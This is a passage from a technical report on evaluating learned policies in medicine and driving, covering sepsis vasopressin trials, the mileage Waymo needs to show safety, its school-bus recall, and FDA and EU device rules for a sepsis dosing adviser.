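Suppose a hospital group wanted to confirm a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of patients in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24+0.2275)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

or nearly 3,000 in total. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two death rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

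Even this is optimistic for an advisory policy, because doctors will ignore some of the advice and many patients would have received the same treatment without it. If the software changes treatment in only half the patients who could benefit, the five-point fall shrinks to 2.5 points, and the trial needs about 6,000 patients per arm. Randomising whole hospitals raises the number again, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. A 60-patient pilot is therefore far too small to show whether a policy saves lives.

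### Randomised trials of vasopressin

The older trials were too small to find an effect of that size. NEJM Clinician summarises VASST as a double-blind comparison of vasopressin with extra norepinephrine in 778 patients. With 389 patients per arm, the formula gives a good chance of detecting a fall only if it is about ten points or more. Treatment in the trial also started late. Patients had to have been on norepinephrine for six hours before they could enter, according to *Cytokines and Signaling Molecules Predict Clinical Outcomes in Sepsis*, and the average delay between meeting the criteria and getting the study drug was nearly 12 hours.

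VASST found no significant reduction in deaths overall. Patients with less severe shock seemed to do better on vasopressin, and Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this in support of their rule. However, the test for a difference between the severity groups gave p = 0.10. A second trial, VANISH, tested starting vasopressin earlier, as an alternative to norepinephrine. According to 2 Minute Medicine, it found no significant difference in 28-day mortality or days free of kidney failure. Its patients were relatively well, though, and few developed kidney failure.

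Unlike those two trials, VASSPR (NCT06217562) addressed when to add vasopressin. Peltan and colleagues randomised 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho to one of two strategies and switched each hospital to the other every month. Under one strategy, the advice was to add vasopressin once other vasopressors reached 0.1 µg/kg/min; under the other, the threshold was 0.4 µg/kg/min. A standard order let nurses start the drug at the threshold, pop-up alerts reminded doctors who hadn't ordered it, and doctors could depart from the strategy for any patient. The analysis included all eligible patients, whatever treatment they received.

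The results appeared in October 2026. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that, among 3,959 patients, 31.8% died within 28 days under the lower threshold and 33.0% under the higher one. If the arms were about equal in size, a rough 95% interval for the effect of the lower threshold runs from 4 percentage points fewer deaths to nearly 2 points more, ignoring the grouping by hospital. The lead investigator, Ithan Peltan, told Europa Press' *Sepsis* that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse. The same report mentions that the lower-threshold group had slightly more cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood. The OVISS reward had no separate term for that harm.

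VASSPR compared two fixed dose thresholds, so it did not test the learned rule. The rule also uses the time since shock began, the organ-failure score, lactate and other measurements, and could give different advice to two patients on the same dose. A defender of OVISS could argue that the benefit comes from choosing the right patients.

That defence is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that treats 87% of patients isn't very selective. The rule differs from the doctors' practice mainly in using vasopressin earlier and more widely, and VASSPR produced a similar shift. Patients in that trial had reached a median of 0.14 µg/kg/min of other vasopressors before vasopressin under one strategy and 0.34 under the other. In OVISS, the corresponding norepinephrine doses were 0.20 for the rule and 0.37 for the doctors.

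On the other hand, the two strategies in VASSPR overlapped a lot. Among the patients whose care they were most likely to change, 68.0% got vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one. If mortality fell by the five percentage points that OVISS suggests, but only among those extra 25 patients in every 100, it would fall by about 1.3 points across this group, which is too little for the trial to distinguish from zero. Some other patients got the drug sooner than they otherwise would have, so the expected fall is somewhat larger, but still hard to detect.

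So VASSPR removes the easiest reason to believe OVISS, which was that starting vasopressin earlier is generally better, but it doesn't refute OVISS. I would now want a randomised trial of the rule itself before any hospital adopted it, and I expect it would show a smaller effect than 0.81.

VASSPR's design is probably its most useful contribution here. A health system could test a learned policy the same way, by switching the advice on and off by hospital and month and collecting outcomes from routine records. The Cleveland Clinic is already trying part of this approach in a 300-patient pilot, described in DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, which uses decision support inside the electronic record to randomise patients to early or standard vasopressin.

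### Moving a policy to another setting

A trial in one hospital provides only limited evidence about how a policy will perform in another. The four datasets in OVISS all describe adults with septic shock on norepinephrine, but doctors gave vasopressin to 48% of patients in the Boston data and 20% in a dataset from 208 hospitals across the US. The median norepinephrine dose when doctors started vasopressin was 0.14 µg/kg/min in California and 0.6 in the Pennsylvania hospitals. Recorded use of mechanical ventilation ranged from 9% of patients in Boston to 75% in Pennsylvania, a gap so wide that it probably reflects how the records were extracted as well as how doctors treated patients.

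Shock that begins in the emergency department is a particular problem because two of the external datasets contain only intensive care records, while the Pennsylvania dataset covers patients throughout the hospital. If a patient's shock began at noon and she reached intensive care at 5 PM, the two intensive care datasets may show it starting at 5 PM. Time since shock onset was among the four inputs that most influenced the OVISS rule, so the same patient could get different advice depending on which department's records the software uses.

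A policy trained in intensive care also relies on frequent blood tests and a continuous blood pressure reading, which many emergency patients don't have yet. OVISS filled gaps by carrying the last value forward. That is tolerable when the last value is an hour old, but a patient who has just arrived may have no earlier value. The policy's training data also don't include patients who recover with fluid in the emergency department and never reach intensive care.

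For these reasons, a new hospital or department should repeat the silent stage even if the policy did well in a trial elsewhere. The developers should check the timestamps, recount how many local patients' records support each recommendation, and compare the advice with local practice. If the policy's advice differs from doctors' decisions far more often than it did at the first site, the data or the patients have changed, and the developers need to find out how before anyone sees the advice.

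### Trials in which a learned policy guided care

Very few learned policies have directed treatment in a trial. The clearest example is RL-DITR, a system for adjusting insulin in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues described it in 2023 in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. They used hospital records to fit a model of how patients' glucose responds to insulin, and trained the policy against that model. They tested the system first in simulation, then in a blinded comparison of its doses with doctors' doses, and finally in a feasibility trial.

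In that trial, 16 patients received insulin according to the system, and their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, which is enough to matter clinically. But every patient got the system's doses, so there was no comparison group, and glucose usually falls when people with poorly controlled diabetes enter hospital and staff start adjusting their insulin every day. The trial shows that the system could run on a ward and give workable doses, but not that its doses were better than a doctor's. Sixteen patients are also far too few to rule out occasional episodes of dangerously low glucose.

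Insulin dosing is a sensible place to start testing with patients, for the same reasons that it suits simulation. The effect of a dose shows up within hours, nurses measure it routinely, and they can treat low glucose if they catch it early. Sepsis treatment is less suitable because the outcome that matters comes days or weeks later and can't be reversed.

Reinforcement learning has also been tested in a randomised trial of a lower-risk use, choosing text messages, where a poor choice does very little damage. The REINFORCE trial (Lauffenburger and colleagues, 2024) randomised 60 people with diabetes to personalised messages about taking their medicines or to no messages, and adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages. However, the algorithm learned from patients' responses during the trial, so this is online learning, and a comparison with no messages can't separate the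 value of learning from the value of reminders.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial showing that a policy learned offline reduces deaths in intensive care.

### Reporting guidelines

Two reporting guidelines cover the stages that involve doctors and patients. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for early, small-scale clinical evaluation, when a system first influences real decisions. Researchers who follow it report who used the system and how they were trained, how it fitted into the working day, how often users followed or departed from its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and what the team changed during the evaluation. This is meant to reveal problems with people and workflow before anyone pays for a large trial. If XP2 had followed DECIDE-AI, readers would know how often doctors overrode the AI Clinician and why.

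CONSORT-AI (2020) extends the standard checklist for randomised trials. Researchers have to state which version of the software they tested, what data it needed, how they handled missing or poor-quality inputs, how its output affected decisions, and how they looked for errors. Retraining a learned policy on new data can change its advice, so the trial result applies only to the version that patients received.

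OVISS followed a third guideline, TRIPOD+AI, which covers prediction models. That was reasonable for a study of old records, but prediction models don't choose treatments, so its checklist won't prompt authors to report the effective sample size or the number of recommendations with little support in the log. None of these guidelines sets a safety standard. A trial can report every item and still show that the policy is useless, and regulators decide separately whether to approve the policy as a device.

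## Testing on public roads and how many miles are enough

Developers of driverless cars also give a policy more control step by step, but deaths are much rarer on the road than in intensive care. Among a few thousand patients with septic shock, hundreds die. American drivers cover more than 80 million miles for each road death, so a test fleet can drive for years without producing enough data to show whether its death rate per mile is higher or lower than theirs.

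### From shadow mode to an empty driver's seat

In shadow mode, a person drives while the planner computes what it would have done. As in hospitals, this mainly reveals late data, software faults and strange plans. It is an open-loop test, so it can't show how other drivers would react to the planner.

In supervised driving, the planner controls the car and a safety driver can take over. Other road users react to the planner's choices. But the crash record also reflects the safety driver's skill, so developers simulate what would have happened without each takeover. If safety drivers prevent nine out of ten crashes, a fleet that has one crash per million supervised miles would have ten per million miles without them.

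Driverless service is the first stage in which a company can measure the crash rate of the system as passengers will use it, though remote staff can still give the car guidance when its software requests it. The measured rate applies only to the roads and weather where the fleet has driven. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers, for example, covers only surface streets in cities without much snow. Removing the safety driver also removes a witness, so if an empty car breaks a traffic law without hitting anything, the company may learn of it only from its own monitoring, a police officer or someone else's camera.

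### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven $n$ miles without a death, and each mile carries the same small, independent risk $p$. The highest risk that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves the same equation as in the support audit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is tiny. This is the *rule of three*. If human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs

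$$n = \frac{3}{1.2 \times 10^{-8}} = 250 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without one. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only about a 22% chance.

The test can continue after a death, but the fleet then needs more miles. After one death, the upper bound is about $4.7/n$, so the fleet needs 395 million miles. After three deaths, it needs about 650 million.

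To show an improvement, the fleet's rate has to be clearly lower than the human rate. If $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the fleet's true rate, the mileage that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level is roughly

$$n = \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{\lambda_0} + 0.84\sqrt{\lambda_1}\right)^2}{(\lambda_0 - \lambda_1)^2}$$

By this calculation, a fleet that halves the death rate needs about 1.7 billion miles of driving, and one that cuts it by 20% needs about 12 billion. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to a company statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At 4 million miles a week, 1.7 billion miles would take about eight years and 12 billion would take nearly 58.

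### New software and new cities

These calculations assume that the risk per mile stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. A release used for eight weeks at 4 million miles a week covers 32 million miles. If there are no deaths, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate. To claim that the release is safer than that, the developer has to argue that miles driven on earlier releases still count because the changes didn't make the software less safe. That argument depends on simulation and on regression tests, which repeat old test cases on new software.

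Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that smaller groups of miles give less statistical power and that researchers routinely pool data on different manufacturers' emergency braking systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how the fleet has performed so far, but it provides much weaker evidence about the next release. Waymo relies on a separate safety case to decide whether to deploy a release.

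Moving to a new city raises the same problem. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million driverless miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused a serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. Waymo lists this as a 100% reduction, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have had a 15% chance of the same record. The Atlanta evidence is already strong for crashes with any injury, which Waymo had at a rate of 0.81 per million miles, compared with 6.44 for human drivers.

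Local conditions can also expose faults that didn't appear in earlier driving. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they couldn't safely cross. Millions of miles on dry roads in Phoenix would provide little evidence about that hazard.

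### Waymo's crash rates

The most detailed comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash data come from reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

For the human benchmark, Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. It does not make this correction for the other two outcomes in the table.

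The counts in the table were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates, and don't account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
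| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports its main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than the human benchmarks. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes. The higher figure doesn't show that the cars improved, because there are so few serious crashes that one more or less noticeably changes the percentage.

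The gains also vary by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but it had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, another driver may have run into the back of a Waymo car. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so readers can't tell how often its car braked in a way that the human driver behind it didn't expect.

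Waymo has driven more than 250 million miles, but it doesn't report deaths separately, and it says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result on them. The upper bound on its rate of deadly crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three serious crashes was fatal, and 2.9 if all three were. The national figure of 1.2 per 100 million miles is a rough comparison, because it counts deaths rather than crashes and includes motorways and country roads.

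### How fair is the comparison?

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and many old cars. Waymo would prefer to compare itself with sober, attentive drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed the problem by studying insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo says the study is still under peer review.

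The correction for unreported injuries is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher at night. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. That can't account for much of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by a similar amount.

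The count of serious crashes is easier to doubt. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms a serious injury or death, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95% to 90%. The benefit would disappear only if the human benchmark were more than six times too high, which seems very unlikely.

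Andrew Hawkins reported for The Verge that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo chose which outcomes to measure and the method, but it publishes the files outsiders need to repeat the analysis. The strongest criticism is that a crash rate leaves out dangerous driving that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

### Driving past stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began moving off too early after stopping for school buses.

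NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on. The fault appeared only after a change to a different part of the software, and neither the feature nor the waiting was wrong by itself.

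Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a stopped school bus. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 systems on 10 December. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

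*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Austin's school district had documented 23 such incidents by late January 2026, some of them after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before the August release, that release can't have caused them.

At least one later case had a different cause, an error by the human backup. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened in Austin on 12 January. (The NTSB investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars.) The Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.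 Five human drivers also passed the bus.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo vehicle passed another school bus on 25 March. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency knew of happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

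No official document links the failure to a training method, so there is no basis for treating it as a failure of offline reinforcement learning. The recall report doesn't specify whether the changed predictions came from a learned model or how Waymo trained it, and the field for describing the cause is blank. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) contains 12 requests covering causes, design changes and the car's decision-making, but none about how Waymo trained the system. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause.

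Waymo's chief safety officer said that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Even at 2,000 encounters a week, 12 citations in seven weeks would be fewer than one per 1,000 encounters. By the rule of three, a road test would need about 3,000 realistic encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that happens once in 1,000 encounters.

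The true failure rate was probably higher than the citations suggest. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman notes that cameras on the buses caught these cases, so there may be many more where buses lack cameras. Waymo claims to do better than human drivers around school buses, and mentions more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin. Comparing the two requires knowing how often human drivers and Waymo's cars each encounter school buses. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its number of encounters.

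### Measures that shorten the wait

More frequent events give an answer sooner. The table applies the earlier formula to the human rates in Waymo's comparison.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles to show a 50% reduction | Miles to show a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.012 | 1.7 billion | 12 billion |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 95 million | 680 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 12 million | 89 million |
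| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 5.3 million | 38 million |

Near misses and hard braking are more common still, so they can give a result within days. But a developer who uses them to predict severe harm relies on the equation

$$\lambda_{\text{severe}} = \lambda_{\text{proxy}} \times P(\text{severe} \mid \text{proxy})$$

and usually takes the second factor from human driving. That factor has to be the same for the new policy.

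Waymo's figures suggest that a smaller share of its injury crashes are serious than is the case for human drivers. For human drivers, the share is about 5% to 6% in four of the five cities and 3.4% in Atlanta. At the overall human rate of 5.7%, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. Using injury crashes to predict serious ones therefore made Waymo's cars look more dangerous than they were, perhaps because the cars brake before most impacts. A policy that avoids small bumps but sometimes fails to see a pedestrian would have the opposite pattern, and its low rate of minor crashes would make it look safer than it is.

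Hard braking is more difficult to interpret than a minor crash. Human drivers often brake hard because they noticed something late, whereas software may do so because it noticed something early and reacted at once. A developer can also make hard braking rarer by penalising discomfort in the reward, as Guillen-Perez does. The policy may then learn to brake too gently when a child steps out, so the rate of hard braking would fall as the danger grew. A measure used to train the policy shouldn't also be used as evidence that it is safe.

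Minor crashes need context too. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo as saying that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, by the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car's reaction greatly reduced the harm. But the comparison starts when the child appeared, and a careful driver might already have slowed down outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is examining how the car was meant to behave there.

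Before relying on a proxy, developers should fix its definition and show that it predicted severe crashes in later releases or other cities. Waymo's three serious crashes are too few for that test, so for now the evidence linking a proxy to severe crashes has to come partly from crash physics and human driving data. Developers also need to count violations that involve no impact or sudden braking. For example, none of the measures in the table would record a car rolling slowly past a stopped school bus when no child is crossing.

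## What medical regulators require

Before a company can sell a learned treatment policy to hospitals, it has to find out whether the software is legally a medical device and what evidence the regulator will require. One example is a sepsis adviser like the AI Clinician, which reads the patient's hospital record every four hours and recommends a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for a doctor to accept or reject.

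### When advice counts as a device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software for health professionals from the legal definition of a device. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. FDA issued the guidance on 29 January to correct a 6 January version, which had replaced one from 2022.

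Software has to meet all four conditions to escape regulation as a device.

| Condition for the exemption | The sepsis adviser |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns of repeated measurements | Probably fails, because it uses series of blood pressure readings |
| It works from medical information, such as laboratory results or clinical guidelines | Passes for laboratory results, probably not for monitor readings |
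| It supports a professional's decision without giving a specific directive | Fails if it shows one dose, may pass if it shows a ranked list |
| It lets the professional review the basis of the advice independently, so that she doesn't mainly rely on the software | Probably fails, because the decision is urgent |

On the first condition, FDA gives the example of software that reads hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements from a patient's record to spot deterioration. FDA counts this software as a device, partly because hourly readings form a pattern, while vital signs from separate clinic visits generally don't. An adviser that tracks blood pressure throughout an intensive care stay is much closer to the hourly example.

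On the third condition, the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It gives examples but no general test for when only one option is appropriate. Sepsis dosing is unlikely to qualify because doctors disagree about the right dose.

The fourth condition doesn't exclude machine learning. FDA wants a plain-language description of the method, the data and the validation results. It also wants the advice for each patient to come with the facts behind it and a warning about missing inputs. One of FDA's examples, a tool trained on 100,000 cases that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the condition because doctors can't see which variables drove the advice or whether the developers kept the validation data separate from the training data. A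 sepsis adviser could do better by showing how many similar patients the log contains, what treatment they received and how they fared. A doctor could read that in a minute, but she couldn't tell whether the patients who got the higher dose were already sicker.

Full disclosure still isn't enough for an exemption if the decision is urgent. FDA reasons that a professional is then unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that urgency makes people rely more on automated suggestions. It doesn't set a limit in hours, but its examples weigh against treating four hours as enough time. A webinar for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), lists a tool that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as failing the fourth condition. An alarm for sepsis is also a device. But software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood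 panel and suggests several intravenous fluids for hydration can be exempt, so software that gives advice about much the same fluids can be either a device or exempt.

### How much the 2026 revision changed

The revision dropped urgency from the third condition but kept it under the fourth, as Faruq and Deoras explained. Lawyers disagree about how much the new guidance matters. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental in its title, while Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift in FDA's approach to digital health. The revision does not change the answer for a sepsis adviser.

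A company could dispute that answer. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought FDA had added conditions that Congress didn't write. Urgency is arguably one of these, since the statute's four conditions don't mention it. But even if the company won that argument, it wouldn't help this product much, because the condition about patterns of measurements is in the statute.

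### Routes to market

FDA explains the routes to market in a 2024 Federal Register order about a related product. By law, a new type of device is automatically in class III, whatever its risk, and needs *premarket approval*, the most demanding route. A company can avoid this with a *510(k)*, which shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, or with a *De Novo* request, which asks FDA to put a new type of device in class I or II. If FDA agrees to class II, it usually sets *special controls*, requirements that every later product of that type must also meet.

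Two existing device types are close to the sepsis adviser, but neither fits. One covers software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis. FDA (2026) cleared one such product, from Bayesian Health, in April, but it isn't meant for monitoring how patients respond to treatment, according to Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, a copy of the public record. The other type covers software that predicts a patient's response to fluid, but not software that chooses a vasopressor dose. The adviser would therefore probably need its own De Novo request or premarket approval.

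### What FDA accepted for fluid advice

The first product of the second type was Edwards Lifesciences' Assisted Fluid Management. During surgery, it suggests when to give a *bolus*, a quick dose of fluid, and a clinician decides whether to give it. FDA's name for the type includes "open loop", which here means that a person carries out the treatment. The term does not refer to open-loop testing.

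Edwards filed its request in June 2019, and the FDA granted it 17 months later. Innolitics' *Acumen Assisted Fluid Management (AFM) Software Feature* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. Edwards tested the software on pigs, simulated errors in the fluid volumes that users type in, and watched 30 anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists use it. The main evidence was a prospective study of 330 surgical patients, with no comparison group. Edwards ran the study under an investigational device exemption, which is the FDA's permission to test an unapproved device on people.

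The study measured how often a bolus increased the blood pumped per heartbeat by the amount the clinician had chosen. After the software's firm recommendations, this happened 66.1% of the time (95% interval 62.1% to 69.7%), against a benchmark of 30% from an earlier trial. But clinicians declined 324 of the 803 firm recommendations, and nobody knows how those patients would have responded. FDA calculated that the rate could be as low as 37% if every declined bolus would have failed. Off-policy evaluation also lacks outcomes for recommended actions that clinicians did not take.

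FDA accepted the product despite this, and without evidence that it improved survival or reduced complications. That was defensible because the tool's claim was modest and it was meant for operations where clinicians can see other vital signs and the response to a bolus appears within minutes. A developer who claimed that a sepsis adviser saves lives would be asking FDA to accept much more. The developer could instead claim only that the advice helps keep blood pressure in range. The trial would be shorter, but it would test blood pressure control, whereas the policy's reward is survival.

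The FDA also required a safeguard against fluid overload. Before the software gives any advice, the clinician enters a limit on the total fluid the patient should receive. When the total comes within 500 ml of that limit, the software prompts the clinician to update it and stops making recommendations until the clinician responds. This works like the action masks described earlier, except that the clinician can raise the limit.

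Edwards describes the algorithm as rule-based. It adapts to a patient's earlier responses during an operation but doesn't use them for later patients, so it isn't an offline reinforcement learning policy. Public summaries often leave the method unclear. For example, the summary for a second algorithm that Edwards added later doesn't explain how the company developed it. Readers therefore can't tell from such summaries whether the FDA has ever authorised a dosing policy learned by reinforcement learning.

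### When old records were enough

The clearance of that second algorithm comes closest here to a regulator accepting logged data as evidence. The original software gives two kinds of prompt, a firm recommendation and a suggestion to try a test bolus. The second algorithm rechecks each prompt and may change it from one kind to the other. FDA (2024) cleared it using 1,229 archived data points from 307 patients in the original study, without any new patients taking part.

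Edwards could answer the question with old records because the change didn't alter when the software prompts a clinician or how much fluid it suggests. The study had already recorded what happened after each bolus, so Edwards only had to sort those outcomes under new labels. Clinicians might accept a prompt more readily under its new label, which the old records can't show. A new sepsis policy would recommend doses that many recorded patients never received, so its developer would have to estimate what would have happened at those doses.

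The table compares some of FDA's special controls for fluid advice with what an off-policy estimate could contribute if FDA asked for similar evidence about the sepsis adviser.

| FDA's requirement | What an off-policy estimate contributes |
|---|---|
| Clinical testing under the expected conditions of use | Very little, because the recorded doctors never saw the advice |
| Patients who represent the intended users | A comparison of the heavily weighted patients with the rest, which may reveal a poor match |
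| Evidence linking recommendations, treatments and physiological results | An estimate that depends on support and on the absence of hidden confounding |
| Clinical validation on independent data | A partial answer, if no patient in the test data influenced training or model selection |
| Safeguards against fluid overload | Nothing; this needs hard limits and tests of them |
| An assessment of how people use the software | Nothing |

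The estimate can still help a regulator decide whether a first trial is justified and which patients to exclude from it. A developer who submits the estimate as the main proof of benefit will probably struggle to meet the requirement in the first row, even if the effective sample size is large.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers the whole life cycle and recommends that companies describe their data, model development, validation and plans for monitoring performance. For a device that uses offline reinforcement learning, the description would also need to cover the reward and the behaviour policy, which an ordinary description of a prediction model would not include.

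### Retraining under an agreed plan

Companies normally have to apply to FDA again before making a significant change to a device. Edwards needed seven and a half months to get its second algorithm cleared. With a *predetermined change control plan*, FDA authorises certain future changes as part of the original application, and the company can then make them without a new one (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The plan contains the planned changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

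Suppose the sepsis company wants to retrain its policy every year on new records from the same kind of intensive care unit, keeping the inputs, dose levels, reward and hard limits the same. A plan could probably cover this if it fixed the tests and pass marks in advance and required the company to restore the old version if a test failed. For example, it could require every new recommendation to rest on at least 300 similar patients. A plan couldn't cover extending the advice to children or sending doses straight to a pump, because these change what the product is for. Adding vasopressin as a third drug would probably need a new application as well.

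Even the permitted retraining is harder to check than it would be for a sepsis detector. A detector's developer can test each new version on patients whose diagnosis is known, but the plan for a dosing policy would probably have to include an off-policy estimate among its acceptance criteria. Small changes also add up over a hospital stay. If a new version changes 3% of recommendations, independently at each step, about 42% of patients with 18 decisions will get different advice at least once. Once the product is in use, the new records also include decisions that doctors made after seeing its advice.

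A cautious plan would therefore allow only changes that the logged data support well, with each change run silently before release. FDA hasn't authorised a change plan for either of the most similar products. Its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists none for the 2024 version of the fluid software, and *K250680 Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, an entry in a third-party database, lists none for the sepsis detector.

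### The European Union

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software that informs treatment decisions by the harm those decisions could cause. The default is class IIa, rising to class IIb if the decisions could seriously worsen someone's health and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong vasopressor dose can kill, so the sepsis adviser most likely belongs in class III. Having a doctor review each dose doesn't exempt the adviser or lower its class, because the rule covers software that only provides information.

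For class III devices, the technical file and clinical evidence are assessed by a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. Article 61 requires the manufacturer to run a clinical investigation with patients, with some exceptions, mainly for devices very similar to ones already on the market. There is no obvious existing dosing adviser to use for that comparison. An off-policy estimate could help justify and design the investigation but normally couldn't replace it. The EU could be stricter here than the US, where the FDA might put the same adviser in class II.

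The EU's AI Act adds duties for *high-risk* systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body. Three of them bear directly on offline reinforcement learning:

- Training data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. A log with few examples of a recommended dose would be hard to defend under this rule.
- People overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override it.
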